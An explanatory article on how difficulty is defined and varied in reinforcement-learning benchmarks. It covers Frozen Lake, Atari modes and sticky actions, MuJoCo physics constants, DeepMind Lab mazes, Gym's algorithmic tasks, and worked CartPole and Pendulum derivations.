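# Reinforcement-learning benchmarks with adjustable difficulty: continuous physics settings and discrete problem sizes

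## What it means to make a reinforcement-learning task harder

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect more rewards from its environment. Researchers compare learning methods on standard tasks called benchmarks. Many of the best known come from four suites: the Atari video games, robot simulations built on the MuJoCo physics engine, the 3D mazes of DeepMind Lab, and OpenAI Gym, which gives many such tasks a common interface. Benchmark tasks often have a difficulty setting, such as gravity or the width of a maze, that the designer can change to make the task easier or harder. A task can be harder in several senses, and most experiments measure only one.

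### The frozen lake

*Frozen Lake*, a small game in the Farama Foundation's successor to the OpenAI Gym library, illustrates the basic terms. A player crosses a four-by-four grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving left, down, right or up at each step. Four of the 16 squares are holes. The agent is the program that picks the moves, and its policy is the rule it uses to pick them, which here could be one fixed move for each square. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the player reaches the goal, falls into a hole or has made 100 moves. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode.

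The player earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other move, including falls. Such a reward is called sparse because it arrives rarely, often only at the end of an episode. The agent aims for a high return, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Researchers usually discount later rewards, as Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the shortest crossing of the small lake takes six moves and has a discounted return of 0.95. The game also includes an eight-by-eight lake, where the shortest crossing takes 14 moves and has a discounted return of 0.88.

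Sparse rewards make the larger FrozenLake map slow to learn. If the ice is not slippery and an untrained agent picks directions at random, it will follow one of the shortest routes to the goal about once in 1,400 attempts on the small map and about once in 2.5 million on the larger one. Longer routes raise the chance of reaching the goal on both maps. Every attempt earns a reward of 0 until the first success, so an agent that learns only from reward has nothing to learn from before then.

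Regret is the reward an agent has lost compared with the best possible policy. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines it over L episodes as L times the best achievable expected return, minus the total reward the agent can expect to collect. Leaving the discount aside, an agent that fails in 70 of its first 100 attempts on Frozen Lake's firm ice has a regret of 70. On slippery ice the player sometimes slides sideways, so even the best policy sometimes fails. Regret leaves out these unavoidable failures, while raw reward counts them. A harder setting can lower even the best policy's score, and at the extreme no policy can succeed. An instance of the task is feasible if at least one policy can solve it. Frozen Lake's random map generator makes only maps with a path to the goal.

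### One parameter for gravity and for grid width

Researchers write a task like this as a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ). S is the set of states, here the 16 squares, and A is the set of actions, here the four directions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) adds the distribution of starting states and the horizon T. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

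P encodes how slippery the ice is. By default, the player moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slides to each side with probability 1/3. If the designer raises the success rate to 3/4, the probability of sliding to each side falls to 1/8.

A difficulty setting turns one Markov decision process into a family of them. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak and colleagues, 2015) defines this family using a parameter c, called the context, which determines the transition probabilities, the reward function and the starting distribution, while the actions stay the same. P(s′ | s, a) becomes P(s′ | s, a, c), and R(s, a) becomes R(s, a, c). *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps c constant within an episode and lets it also determine what the agent sees, so a camera angle can be a context too.

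Gravity fits this form at once. If a simulated object falls for a short time Δt, its downward speed goes from v to v + cΔt, with c about 9.8 on Earth and 1.6 on the Moon. Only P changes. Grid width takes a little more work, because a wider lake has more squares and the definition calls for one set of states across all contexts. Let S be every square of the largest lake anyone will use, say 11 by 11. For a lake of width c, P keeps the player inside the top left block of c by c squares, and R pays 1 at the block's far corner. The remaining squares exist on paper and no player ever reaches them. (If the lake has holes, c must carry their positions as well.)

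In practice the two settings still behave differently. A policy that reads the height and speed of a falling object can run under any gravity. Frozen Lake reports the player's position as a single number, the row times the width plus the column, counting from 0. Number 15 is the goal on the four-by-four lake, but the right-hand end of the second row on the eight-by-eight lake. A table of moves for the small lake would therefore assign most of its moves to the wrong squares on the large one, and it has no entries for numbers 16 to 63.

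It also matters whether the agent can observe c. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the CARL library of adjustable tasks, argues that a policy optimal at every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy takes c as an input. In its example, the same action earns a reward of 10 in one context and 1 in another, so an agent that cannot tell the contexts apart has to choose badly in one of them.

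### Continuous, whole-number and categorical settings

A continuous setting, such as the success rate on the ice, a robot's mass or the friction of a floor, can take any value in a range. A problem size is a whole number, such as the width of the lake, the length of an input or the number of levels in a game. A categorical setting is a choice from a list with no natural order, such as a colour scheme or a game mode.

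Kirk and colleagues sort 55 environments along these lines, calling the categories continuous, discrete ordinal and discrete cardinal. In 21 of the 55, they also find another kind of context, a random seed from which the software generates a level. Seeds 7 and 8 may produce levels with nothing in common, so raising or lowering the seed does not adjust difficulty in a predictable way. An experimenter who varies only the seed cannot tell what made one level harder than another.

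### Margin for error, learning cost and transfer

Calling one setting harder than another may mean that it leaves less margin for error, so the agent must stay closer to the best play to succeed. It may instead refer to how much experience an agent needs before it plays well, or to how well a policy from one setting transfers to another.

Margin for error is a property of the task and does not depend on who is playing. One way to measure it in each state is the suboptimality gap, which *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) defines as Δ(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a). V(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. On firm ice with γ = 0.99, a step away from the goal adds two moves and reduces the return by about 2%. A step into a hole reduces the return to zero. For most games,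 nobody can compute these gaps exactly. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) uses a board game in which one number, calculated from the starting position, determines the player's margin for error.

A large gap makes a task less forgiving, but Conserva and colleagues note that it also makes a bad action easier to identify as bad. Other things being equal, an agent therefore needs the fewest samples to recognise its most serious mistakes, while it may need many episodes to find out which of two nearly equal routes is better. Conserva and colleagues call this side of learning estimation complexity.

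Visitation complexity is the difficulty of reaching informative states, and it is high in the frozen lake. Holes and firm ice both give a reward of 0, so before its first success the agent has no data to tell them apart. In *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Conserva and Rauber criticized existing measures of hardness for poorly capturing visitation and estimation complexity together.

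The larger of the two ready-made lakes leaves more margin for error but is harder to learn. It allows 200 moves for a 14-move crossing, which leaves 186 to spare, while the small lake allows 100 moves for a six-move crossing, which leaves 94. Holes take up 16% of the large lake and 25% of the small one. Even so, an untrained agent is far less likely to stumble on the goal in the large lake. How well a policy transfers to a larger lake need not depend on either the margin for error or the difficulty of learning. On a lake without holes, the rule "go right to the edge, then down" works at every width, so a policy of that form would transfer perfectly to a lake so wide that a new agent might never find the goal.

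### Fixed-policy tests and retraining sweeps

A fixed-policy test measures transfer by training an agent at one setting and running it at another without further training. Packer and colleagues, for example, compared agents with physical parameters set to their defaults, to random values in a range around the defaults, and to extreme values outside that range. Kirk and colleagues call the underlying problem zero-shot policy transfer. Researchers often report the result as a generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training settings minus that on the test settings. A gap of zero is weak evidence of skill, because a policy that moves at random is likely to have a gap of zero too.

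A retraining sweep trains a new agent from scratch at each setting, so it measures how much training each setting requires. Pierré, in *Frozenlake benchmark*, ran a small sweep with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated returns for every square and move. Pierré trained the agent 20 times at each of four widths, on ice that was not slippery. The agent learned quickly on the four-by-four lake. It needed about 300 episodes at seven by seven, 800 at nine by nine and 1,800 at 11 by 11. From seven by seven to 11 by 11, the number of squares grows about two and a half times and the number of episodes about sixfold.

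Each width had only one randomly generated map, however, so the layout of the holes changed along with the size. That may explain why the agents unexpectedly collected more reward on the nine-by-nine lake than on the seven-by-seven one. Pierré suspects that the agents never found the best policy on the smaller map.

Neither kind of test measures margin for error directly. An experimenter who knows the best policy can calculate the margin. Otherwise, they can take a good policy at each setting, replace a share of its moves with random ones, and see how fast the success rate drops as that share grows.

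The result of a retraining sweep belongs to the learning algorithm as much as to the task. Three algorithms from the 2010s recur in experiments with adjustable difficulty:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return that will follow each action, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, the actor, alongside a critic that estimates the return to expect, and makes actions more likely when they turn out better than the critic's estimate.
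- PPO (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), also improves a policy directly, but clips its objective so that the learner gains nothing by pushing an action's probability outside a narrow band around its old value.

PPO is still in use. *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to prompting language models, describes PPO as more stable than A2C. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks to replace PPO's clipping.

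The form of the input can also change how hard a task is to learn, even when the rules stay the same. Conserva and colleagues trained DQN on identical tasks, once with pictures as input and once with a list of numbers that fully described the state. The agent had more regret with the pictures in small grid worlds, but more with the numbers in large versions of the Atari games Freeway and Breakout.

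Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, tested whether an agent trained at the target setting always beats one trained at a different setting. They used their own versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, and added random noise to the transition probabilities so the game occasionally jumped to a state its ordinary rules exclude. Some agents trained in the noisy game and others in the clean one, and all of them then played the noisy game.

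In several of the 60 variations, the agents from the clean game scored higher. They tended to lose where the two groups had tried different moves in different situations during training. The averages cover 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 episodes. The main results come from table-based methods like Pierré's, so they may not carry over fully to neural networks.

No agent can outperform the best policy for the noisy game, so agents trained in noise must have fallen short of that policy in the games where they were outperformed. Noise harmed learning more than transfer in those games, so a difficulty curve, which plots performance against the amount of noise, would fall more steeply if agents were retrained at each noise level than if one fixed policy were tested at every level.

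## How Atari, MuJoCo, DeepMind Lab and OpenAI Gym set difficulty

Most published results on these four suites come from tasks at their default settings. Users can change settings in all four, but some changes alter much more of the task than others. Replacing Pong with another Atari game changes the images, rules, rewards and horizon all at once, while doubling a simulated robot's mass changes only one physical parameter.

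### Atari games and their modes

Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) in 2013. It lets agents play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and runs the original games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. The agent sees the screen and chooses among 18 actions, which are the nine joystick positions with and without the fire button. The return is usually the game's score. The suite has more than 100 games (Farebrother and Castro, *CALE*, 2024), and researchers commonly test on about 60 of them.

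In most experiments, difficulty varies only from game to game. Raghu and colleagues place Breakout and Pong at the easy end and Montezuma's Revenge at the very difficult end. In Pong, one side scores after every rally. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player searches an underground maze for keys and jewels, an agent may need thousands of actions to earn its first points, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Pitfall! is hard for a different reason. Random moves there are more likely to lose points than to win them, so simple agents learn to stand still. No single quantity increases from Pong to Montezuma's Revenge, and a list of scores by game is therefore not a difficulty curve. (Both hard games defeated most agents in 2017. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 games of a common test set, these two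 included.)

Many Atari games also had variations, which players chose with switches on the console. ALE at first offered agents only the default mode and difficulty. Machado and colleagues added the other single-player ones and call each pair of a mode and a difficulty a flavour. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, count 414 flavours across 48 games. They see flavours as advantageous because the console had too little memory for a game's flavours to differ much, and because the original designers made them to entertain people, so no researcher chose them to suit an algorithm.

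The designers' freedom is a problem for experimenters, because one switch often changes several things. Mode 1 of Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, adds buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and makes all the vehicles faster. Higher-numbered modes also aren't necessarily harder, since DQN learns mode 4 far more easily than mode 1.

### What DQN did in an unfamiliar mode

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used 13 flavours of four games. They trained DQN for 50 million frames in each game's default flavour, which is nearly ten days of play at 60 frames a second. They then tested the trained agents for 100 episodes in each of the game's other flavours, without further training. For comparison, they also trained agents from scratch for 50 million frames in each of those flavours. The table shows average scores over five runs.

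| Game and flavour | What differs from the default | Agent from the default flavour | Agent trained in the new flavour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, mode 1 | Buses, more vehicles, higher speeds | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Freeway, mode 1, difficulty 1 | As above, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Freeway, mode 4 | Some cars speed up and slow down | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero, mode 1 | Play starts at level 5 | 82.1 | 1,425.2 |
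| Hero, mode 2 | Play starts at a later level still | 33.9 | 326.1 |
| Breakout, mode 12 | Bricks stay invisible until the ball hits one | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1 | The shields move from side to side | 258.9 | 753.6 |
| Space Invaders, mode 1, difficulty 1 | Moving shields and a wider ship | 140.4 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders, mode 9 | Aliens stay invisible until the player hits one | 179.0 | 518.0 |

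Mode 4 of Freeway, in which some cars change speed, gives the clearest comparison. Agents trained from scratch scored 29.9 in mode 4 and 31.4 in the default flavour, so the two are about equally hard to learn. Yet the agent trained in the default flavour lost half its score when it was moved to mode 4. A person could play both by going up and avoiding the cars, but DQN seems to have learned something more specific to the traffic it trained on.

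Farebrother and colleagues also tested the default agent in the other flavours after every 500,000 frames of training. In the two mode 1 flavours of Freeway, its score rose and then fell as training in the default flavour continued. This is the usual pattern of overfitting, in which a learner fits the details of its training data and does worse on new cases. In mode 4, the score levelled off instead. The other three games showed no clear rise and fall.

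Results from Hero, in which the player works through mazes to rescue trapped miners, are harder to interpret. The default agent could reach level 3 and sometimes level 4, while mode 1 begins at level 5. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the agent had memorised routes, since level 5 adds few new rules. But level 5 also has an unfamiliar maze, so the effect of difficulty cannot be separated from the effect of layout.

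In Freeway, a transferred agent could score higher than a newly trained one. The new agents averaged 4.8 in mode 1 with a standard deviation of 9.3, about what one successful run and four failures would produce. The chicken scores only when it reaches the far side, and an untrained agent rarely gets it there through heavier traffic.

A second group of default agents trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. Both are common remedies for overfitting. These agents scored 5.8 in mode 1 without having trained on it, and 4.4 at difficulty 1, where the new agents had scored nothing. After another 50 million frames in the new flavour, they reached 25.4 in both. New agents trained for the same total of 100 million frames reached only 7.5 and 2.5. A score of 25 was therefore feasible, and the low scores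 from scratch reflect the sparse reward. The head start did not help in mode 2 of Hero, where the retrained agents scored 211.0 and the new ones 323.5.

### Random repeats, skipped frames and a continuous joystick

ALE has a continuous setting that applies to every game. The original console had no source of randomness, so an agent could score well by memorising one good sequence of actions. Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to prevent this. With a certain probability, 0.25 by default, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of executing the new one. Raising the probability makes precise timing harder without changing the screen or the rules.

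Researchers also make choices that alter the task without describing them as difficulty settings. Most let the agent act only on every fourth or fifth frame and repeat its action in between, which shortens the horizon and makes learning easier. Some end a training episode when the player loses a life, while others wait until the game is over. Machado and colleagues recommend waiting until the game is over, and warn that papers often compare scores obtained under different rules as if they were equivalent.

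The Continuous Arcade Learning Environment (CALE) replaces the 18 actions with three continuous numbers: how far the agent pushes the joystick, in what direction, and how hard it presses the fire button. The games respond only to nine joystick positions, so the software uses a threshold τ to convert each push into one of them. If an agent pushes the stick 0.50 to the left and 0.35 up, where 1 is the furthest it can go, the game registers up and left with τ = 0.3, only left with τ = 0.4, and nothing with τ = 0.6. A full diagonal push moves the stick 0.71 in each direction, so the agent cannot move diagonally when τ is above 0.71.

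The threshold therefore adjusts difficulty continuously without altering the game. Farebrother and Castro tested it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning method for continuous actions, and found that higher thresholds lowered SAC's scores. They used a threshold of τ = 0.5 for their other tests. Over 200 million frames, SAC scored far below DQN overall, but higher in Asteroids, Bowling and Centipede.

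Something other than the continuous joystick may explain that gap. Researchers had tuned DQN for Atari but had not tuned SAC for CALE. A version of SAC with discrete actions also did worse than the continuous one. In many games, DQN had fewer actions available. Breakout, for example, needs only four, and ALE removes the rest by default, but a continuous joystick can still trigger them.

The Farama Foundation now hosts ALE, which includes CALE. Since 2024, ALE has worked directly with Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI Gym, according to the foundation's *Release Notes* for a related compatibility tool.

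### MuJoCo robots

MuJoCo is a physics engine, a program that calculates how bodies move when forces act on them. The "MuJoCo tasks" in most papers are a small set of simulated-robot tasks from OpenAI Gym. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) adapted a few of them from an earlier benchmark, rllab. One is the half-cheetah, a flat, two-legged runner. At each step the agent receives 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and sets the force at six joints. The reward is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for effort. The agent gets this reward at every step, unlike in Frozen Lake, so even a clumsy agent can learn from it.

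Each standard robot has one body and one set of physical constants, defined in a text file called the model file. The file sets the strength of gravity, the size and mass or density of each body part, the friction of surfaces, the range and stiffness of joints and the power of motors. Users can edit any of these numbers, and in version 5 of the tasks they can also supply a different model file when they create the task. Raghu and colleagues count this continuous variation as an advantage of environments with simulated physics. However, most published scores come from the default file, so they measure performance at only one of the many possible settings for each robot.

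Other options change the task rather than the robot's physics. A user can change how much the reward penalises effort, how much the starting position varies and, for robots that can fall over, how low the body may sink before the episode ends. A stricter height limit leaves less margin for error.

Changing a constant such as mass leaves the lists of observations and actions intact, so an agent trained on a light robot can run on a heavy one. Changing the number of body parts, however, alters both lists. The standard four-legged ant has two motors in each leg, so a fifth leg would raise the number of actions from eight to ten and add joint readings to the observation. A network trained on the original ant would no longer fit these inputs and outputs.

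The version number of a task also matters. Gym 0.24 introduced version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks, which connects to the engine through a different software package. The package used by versions 2 and 3 has no maintainer, and in June 2025 Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* announced their move to a separate project, Gymnasium-Robotics. Versions 4 and 5 remain in Gymnasium. The engine is free and open source. DeepMind bought it in 2021 and published the code in 2022.

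### DeepMind Lab's mazes and levels

DeepMind Lab is a first-person 3D world. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (*DeepMind Lab*, 2016) built it on the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game. The agent can move, jump, crouch and look around. In the example levels, it collects apples and melons while avoiding lemons, navigates mazes, or plays laser tag against computer-controlled opponents.

The three kinds of maze level form a ladder of difficulty, although the paper does not call them that:

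- In the static mazes, the layout and the goal stay the same in every episode and only the starting place changes. An agent can learn the way to the goal during training.
- In the random-goal mazes, the layout stays the same but the goal moves between episodes. The agent has to find the goal first, and can then use its knowledge of the maze to return quickly.
- In the random maze, the software generates a new layout for every episode. The agent has three minutes to explore it and then reach the goal as many times as it can.

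The three levels use the same image and action formats but differ in how much the agent must find out within an episode. A lower score on the random maze does not necessarily mean poor learning, because even the best policy has to spend some of its three minutes exploring. Measuring regret, the gap from the best policy's score, would exclude this unavoidable loss, but nobody knows that score exactly. The 2016 paper reports how fast the software runs and leaves learning results to other papers.

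For finer control, a user can write a new map as plain text, with an asterisk for each piece of wall and letters for doors and starting points. The width of the maze is then a problem size, much like the width of Frozen Lake. The agent's view has the same number of pixels however large the maze is, so an agent trained in a small maze can at least be run in a large one. Short Lua scripts control the rest of a level, including opponents, objects to collect, rewards and the conditions for a restart.

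Users also choose the screen resolution and frame rate when they start the program. Increasing the resolution from 84 by 84 pixels to 320 by 240 gives the agent about 11 times as many pixels. In a static maze, this reduced the speed from 200 frames a second to 27 on an ordinary processor, but only from 997 to 950 on a graphics card. The larger image may show more detail, but a network built for the smaller one cannot process it without resizing. The frame rate changes the horizon, since three minutes contain 10,800 frames at 60 frames a second and 5,400 at 30.

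Later researchers varied the levels much more extensively. *A Generalist Agent* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's multi-purpose network Gato, describes 18 "parent" levels that generate a new map for each episode. Settings in the generator control the types of structure that appear, the difficulty of the language instructions and whether certain tools are present. DeepMind also had 237 handmade levels, and trained Gato on 254 of the combined 255. The levels are highly varied but do not form an ordered scale, since neighbouring levels can differ in several settings at once.

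*Unity* (2018), which introduced a competing platform, describes DeepMind Lab's physics as primitive and its underlying technology as decades old, and notes that every Lab task has to use a first-person view. Lab therefore suits experiments on maze size, memory and exploration better than experiments on mass or friction.

### OpenAI Gym's common interface

OpenAI Gym includes the Atari games and the MuJoCo robots, along with small classic tasks such as CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Its main contribution was a common way to run them. The reset command starts an episode and returns the first observation. The step command carries out an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode has ended. Brockman and colleagues deliberately left the design of the agent open, so the same training program can work with any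 task whose observations and actions it can handle.

Gym's interface has no standard difficulty setting. In 2016, Brockman and colleagues intended each task to be solved from scratch and left sequences of increasingly difficult tasks for later. Gym did include a few tasks in ready-made sizes. Besides the two frozen lakes, the first release had Go on 9×9 and 19×19 boards. The larger board has 361 points where the agent can play, up from 81, so both the observation and the choice of actions grow with the problem size.

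Gym's version numbers can also conceal a difficulty setting. Brockman and colleagues promised a new number whenever a task changed, because scores from before and after would not be comparable. In CartPole, the agent earns one point for each step that the pole stays up, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps in version 0 and 500 in version 1. A perfect agent therefore scores 200 in version 0 and 500 in version 1, although the cart and pole are identical.

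### Copying, reversing and adding

Gym's algorithmic tasks were its most direct use of problem size. They came from *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015), and Brockman and colleagues described their difficulty as something a user could choose by varying the length of a sequence. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the six tasks in rough order of difficulty:

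1. Copy: write out a sequence of characters.
2. DuplicatedInput: write each character once when the input contains it twice.
3. RepeatCopy: write the sequence forwards, backwards and forwards again.
4. Reverse: write the sequence backwards.
5. ReversedAddition: add two numbers.
6. ReversedAddition3: add three numbers.

The agent sees only one character at a time. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) describes each action as three choices: which way to move, whether to write, and which character to write. A longer sequence requires no new kinds of observation or action, so the same policy can run at any length, whereas a wider grid in Frozen Lake renumbers the squares. However, the agent needs a memory, because the current character rarely contains enough information to choose the next action.

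In the addition task, the agent has to remember the digit it has just read and any carry. The two numbers are written in base 3, one above the other in a grid, with the least significant digit first. If the first column contains two 2s, the agent reads the upper digit, moves down and reads the lower one. The sum is 4, which is 11 in base 3, so it writes 1 and carries 1 to the next column. The same rule applies to every column, so adding longer numbers takes more steps but no extra knowledge.

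Each correct character earns a reward of 1. A wrong character earns −0.5 and ends the episode, and taking too many steps earns −1. The input length therefore also sets the highest possible score, so copying five characters perfectly earns 5 points and copying 30 earns 30.

Gym lengthened the inputs automatically. An agent began with inputs of about two characters and received longer ones once it was consistently solving the short ones. In the 2016 experiments, training inputs ranged from two to 33 characters. *Bridging the Gap* calls this built-in progression from easy to hard an implicit curriculum. It also adds a version of addition without the curriculum, called "Hard ReversedAddition".

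The curriculum helps an agent learn but makes agents harder to compare. Two agents in the same task may face different inputs, because the better one has moved on to longer sequences. The better agent's score can also rise just because longer sequences have more characters to get right. A retraining sweep needs a fixed length for each new agent, so an experimenter would have to switch off the automatic increase.

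The 2016 paper compared two methods, REINFORCE and UREX, on five of the tasks. REINFORCE is a basic method that makes actions more likely after a high reward, and the paper used it with a bonus for varied behaviour. UREX gives extra weight to action sequences that earned a high reward but still have a low probability under the policy. For each task, the paper tested 12 combinations of training settings, with five runs of each.

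| Task | Runs solved by REINFORCE, with a medium bonus | Runs solved by UREX |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| DuplicatedInput | 73.3% | 100.0% |
| RepeatCopy | 11.6% | 18.3% |
| Reverse | 3.3% | 16.6% |
| ReversedAddition | 1.6% | 30.0% |

Addition was the hardest of the five tasks for REINFORCE, but UREX solved it more often than it solved Reverse or RepeatCopy. Training lasted much longer on some tasks than on others, so the percentages do not measure the tasks' relative difficulty exactly. But both methods had the same amount of training on each task, and their rankings still differed. None of the methods made much progress on adding three numbers, and the experiment left that task out.

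The paper also tested the trained agents, with their policies fixed, on much longer numbers. Five of the 60 agents that UREX had trained on addition could add numbers of up to 2,000 digits without an observed mistake, about 60 times the longest training input. Each agent was tested on 100 random inputs at each length until it made an error. UREX had solved the task in 18 of the 60 runs, so most of the agents that passed at the training lengths had not learned a rule that works at every length.

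Gym no longer includes the six algorithmic tasks. Version 0.20.0 moved them to outside repositories (Farama Foundation, *v0.20.0 Release Notes*), and they are now in the package *gym algorithmic*. That package still uses the original Gym, which has had no updates since October 2022. Gym's maintained successor, Gymnasium, has kept Frozen Lake, CartPole and the MuJoCo robots but not the algorithmic tasks (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Gymnasium*). Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments today has to run the old software or adapt the tasks to the new interface.

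### The settings side by side

An agent can take a fixed-policy test only if it can read the observations and choose among the actions at the new setting. The last two columns of the table show where that is possible without changing the agent.

| Suite | Setting | Kind | What it changes | Same observation space? | Same action space? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Choice of game | Categorical | Pictures, rules, rewards and horizon | Yes, the same screen format | Yes, if the agent uses all 18 actions |
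| Atari | Mode and difficulty switches | Mostly categorical | Speeds, objects, visibility, penalties or starting level | Yes | Yes, if the agent uses all 18 actions |
| Atari | Probability of a repeated action | Continuous | How reliably the game obeys the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Atari (CALE) | Joystick threshold | Continuous | How far the agent must push to move | Yes | Yes |
| MuJoCo | Mass, friction, gravity and other constants | Continuous | How the robot responds to forces | Yes | Yes |
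| MuJoCo | Number of legs | Problem size | The body the agent controls | No | No |
| DeepMind Lab | Width of the maze | Problem size | Distance to the goal and the amount to explore | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind Lab | Fixed or changing goal and layout | Categorical | What the agent must find out in each episode | Yes | Yes |
| DeepMind Lab | Screen resolution | Problem size | Detail in the picture | No | Yes |
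| OpenAI Gym | Size of the Go board | Problem size | Length of the game and number of possible moves | No | No |
| OpenAI Gym | Input length in the algorithmic tasks | Problem size | Horizon and highest possible score | Yes | Yes |

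## Changing the physics: mass, length, friction and force

Physics settings are convenient for fixed-policy tests because they change the transition function P but not the lists of observations and actions. Most settings in CARL, the library of adjustable tasks from Benjamins and colleagues, are of this kind. Of its 145 settings, 99% affect the transitions, 4% shape the reward, and 91% are continuous.

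Changing the physics can still change the rewards. Some versions of the half-cheetah task subtract a penalty for energy use, so a robot with a heavier torso may receive less reward for walking the same distance. For this reason, Packer and colleagues counted successes, such as walking 20 metres, instead of adding up rewards.

It is often unclear whether raising or lowering a physics setting makes a task harder. Two of Gym's small control tasks have equations simple enough that we can check.

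### CartPole: a longer pole falls more slowly

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to keep a pole upright. An episode ends early if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre (Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*). By default the cart has a mass of 1, the pole has a mass of 0.1 and a half-length of 0.5, each push has a force of 10, and gravity is 9.8.

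For a small tilt θ and no push, Gym's equation of motion reduces to

θ″ = k²θ, with k² = g / [l(4/3 − m/M)],

where θ″ is the angular acceleration, l is half the pole's length, m is the pole's mass and M is the mass of the pole and cart together. Once the pole is falling, its tilt grows in proportion to e^(kt) and doubles every 0.693/k seconds. At the default settings k is about 3.97, so the tilt doubles every 0.17 seconds, or about nine control steps. (A pole that starts at rest takes about twice as long over its first doubling.) The agent has to push at every step, but alternating pushes to the left and right roughly cancel out.

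| Half-length of the pole | Steps for the tilt to double | Steps to fall from 1° to 12° | Change in turning speed from one push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6 | 22 | 0.59 radians per second |
| 0.5 (default) | 9 | 31 | 0.29 radians per second |
| 1.0 | 12 | 44 | 0.15 radians per second |

A longer pole gives the agent more time to correct a mistake. It also lets the agent correct more finely, because each push turns the pole less. The pole's mass has a much smaller effect, though a lighter pole does fall a little more slowly. At the default length, the tilt doubles in 8.9 steps at a mass of 0.05 and in 7.8 steps at 0.5.

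Packer and colleagues state the opposite, that a very light and long pole would be harder to balance. They offer no measurement or derivation, but one possible reason is that with a long enough pole, the cart would reach the end of its track. Gravity and the push both turn a longer pole more slowly, in the same proportion, so a correction takes longer. The cart keeps moving in the meantime, and it has to travel about twice as far to get back under a pole twice as long that leans at the same angle. At half-lengths near 1, an agent that keeps the cart near the center probably has plenty of room, but one that lets it drift may not.

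Benjamins and colleagues come closest to measuring how physics settings affect difficulty. They trained C51, a relative of DQN, on a range of pole lengths and intervals between control steps, then tested it over a wider range. The agent did worst when a long interval was combined with a very short or very long pole. The equation explains the poor results with short poles, which fall quickly and leave little time to react. It does not explain the poor results with long poles, which may be due to the limited track or poor transfer. The agent did much better when the team varied length and gravity instead, and they suspect that the two effects cancel out. That fits the equation, in which k depends on g/l, although the effects cancel only when length and gravity rise or fall together.

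None of this shows which pole is harder to learn to balance. Testing that would require retraining the agent at each pole length, with all other settings fixed, and reporting a separate score for each length.

### Pendulum: a heavier or longer rod changes the strategy

In Gym's Pendulum task, a rod hangs from a pivot and the agent applies a turning force, or torque, to swing it upright and hold it there. Gravity is 10, the torque is at most 2 in either direction, and an episode lasts 200 steps (Farama Foundation's *Pendulum*). The default mass and length are both 1, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds.

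Suppose the rod starts at rest at the bottom and the agent applies a steady torque u in one direction. By the time the rod has turned through an angle φ, measured in radians, the torque has supplied uφ of energy and lifting the rod has used up (mgl/2)(1 − cos φ), where l is now the full length. The rod keeps rising only while the energy supplied exceeds the energy used, which requires

u > (mgl/2) × (1 − cos φ)/φ.

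The fraction (1 − cos φ)/φ peaks at 0.725, when the rod has turned about 134 degrees. A rod that gets past that angle will reach the top. With u = 2 and g = 10, the rod reaches the top when mass times length is below about 0.55.

The default pendulum has a mass times length of 1, so one push is not enough to bring it upright. A steady push lifts it to about 49 degrees from the bottom, where it stops and falls back. If the agent reverses the torque at that moment, the rod first moves away from upright, then swings up to about 122 degrees on the other side. A second reversal takes it over the top.

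A gradual change in mass or length can therefore change the kind of task. Above the threshold, the agent has to build up energy by swinging back and forth, while below it the agent can push in one direction and then brake. The average score over a range of masses may combine success at one task with failure at the other.

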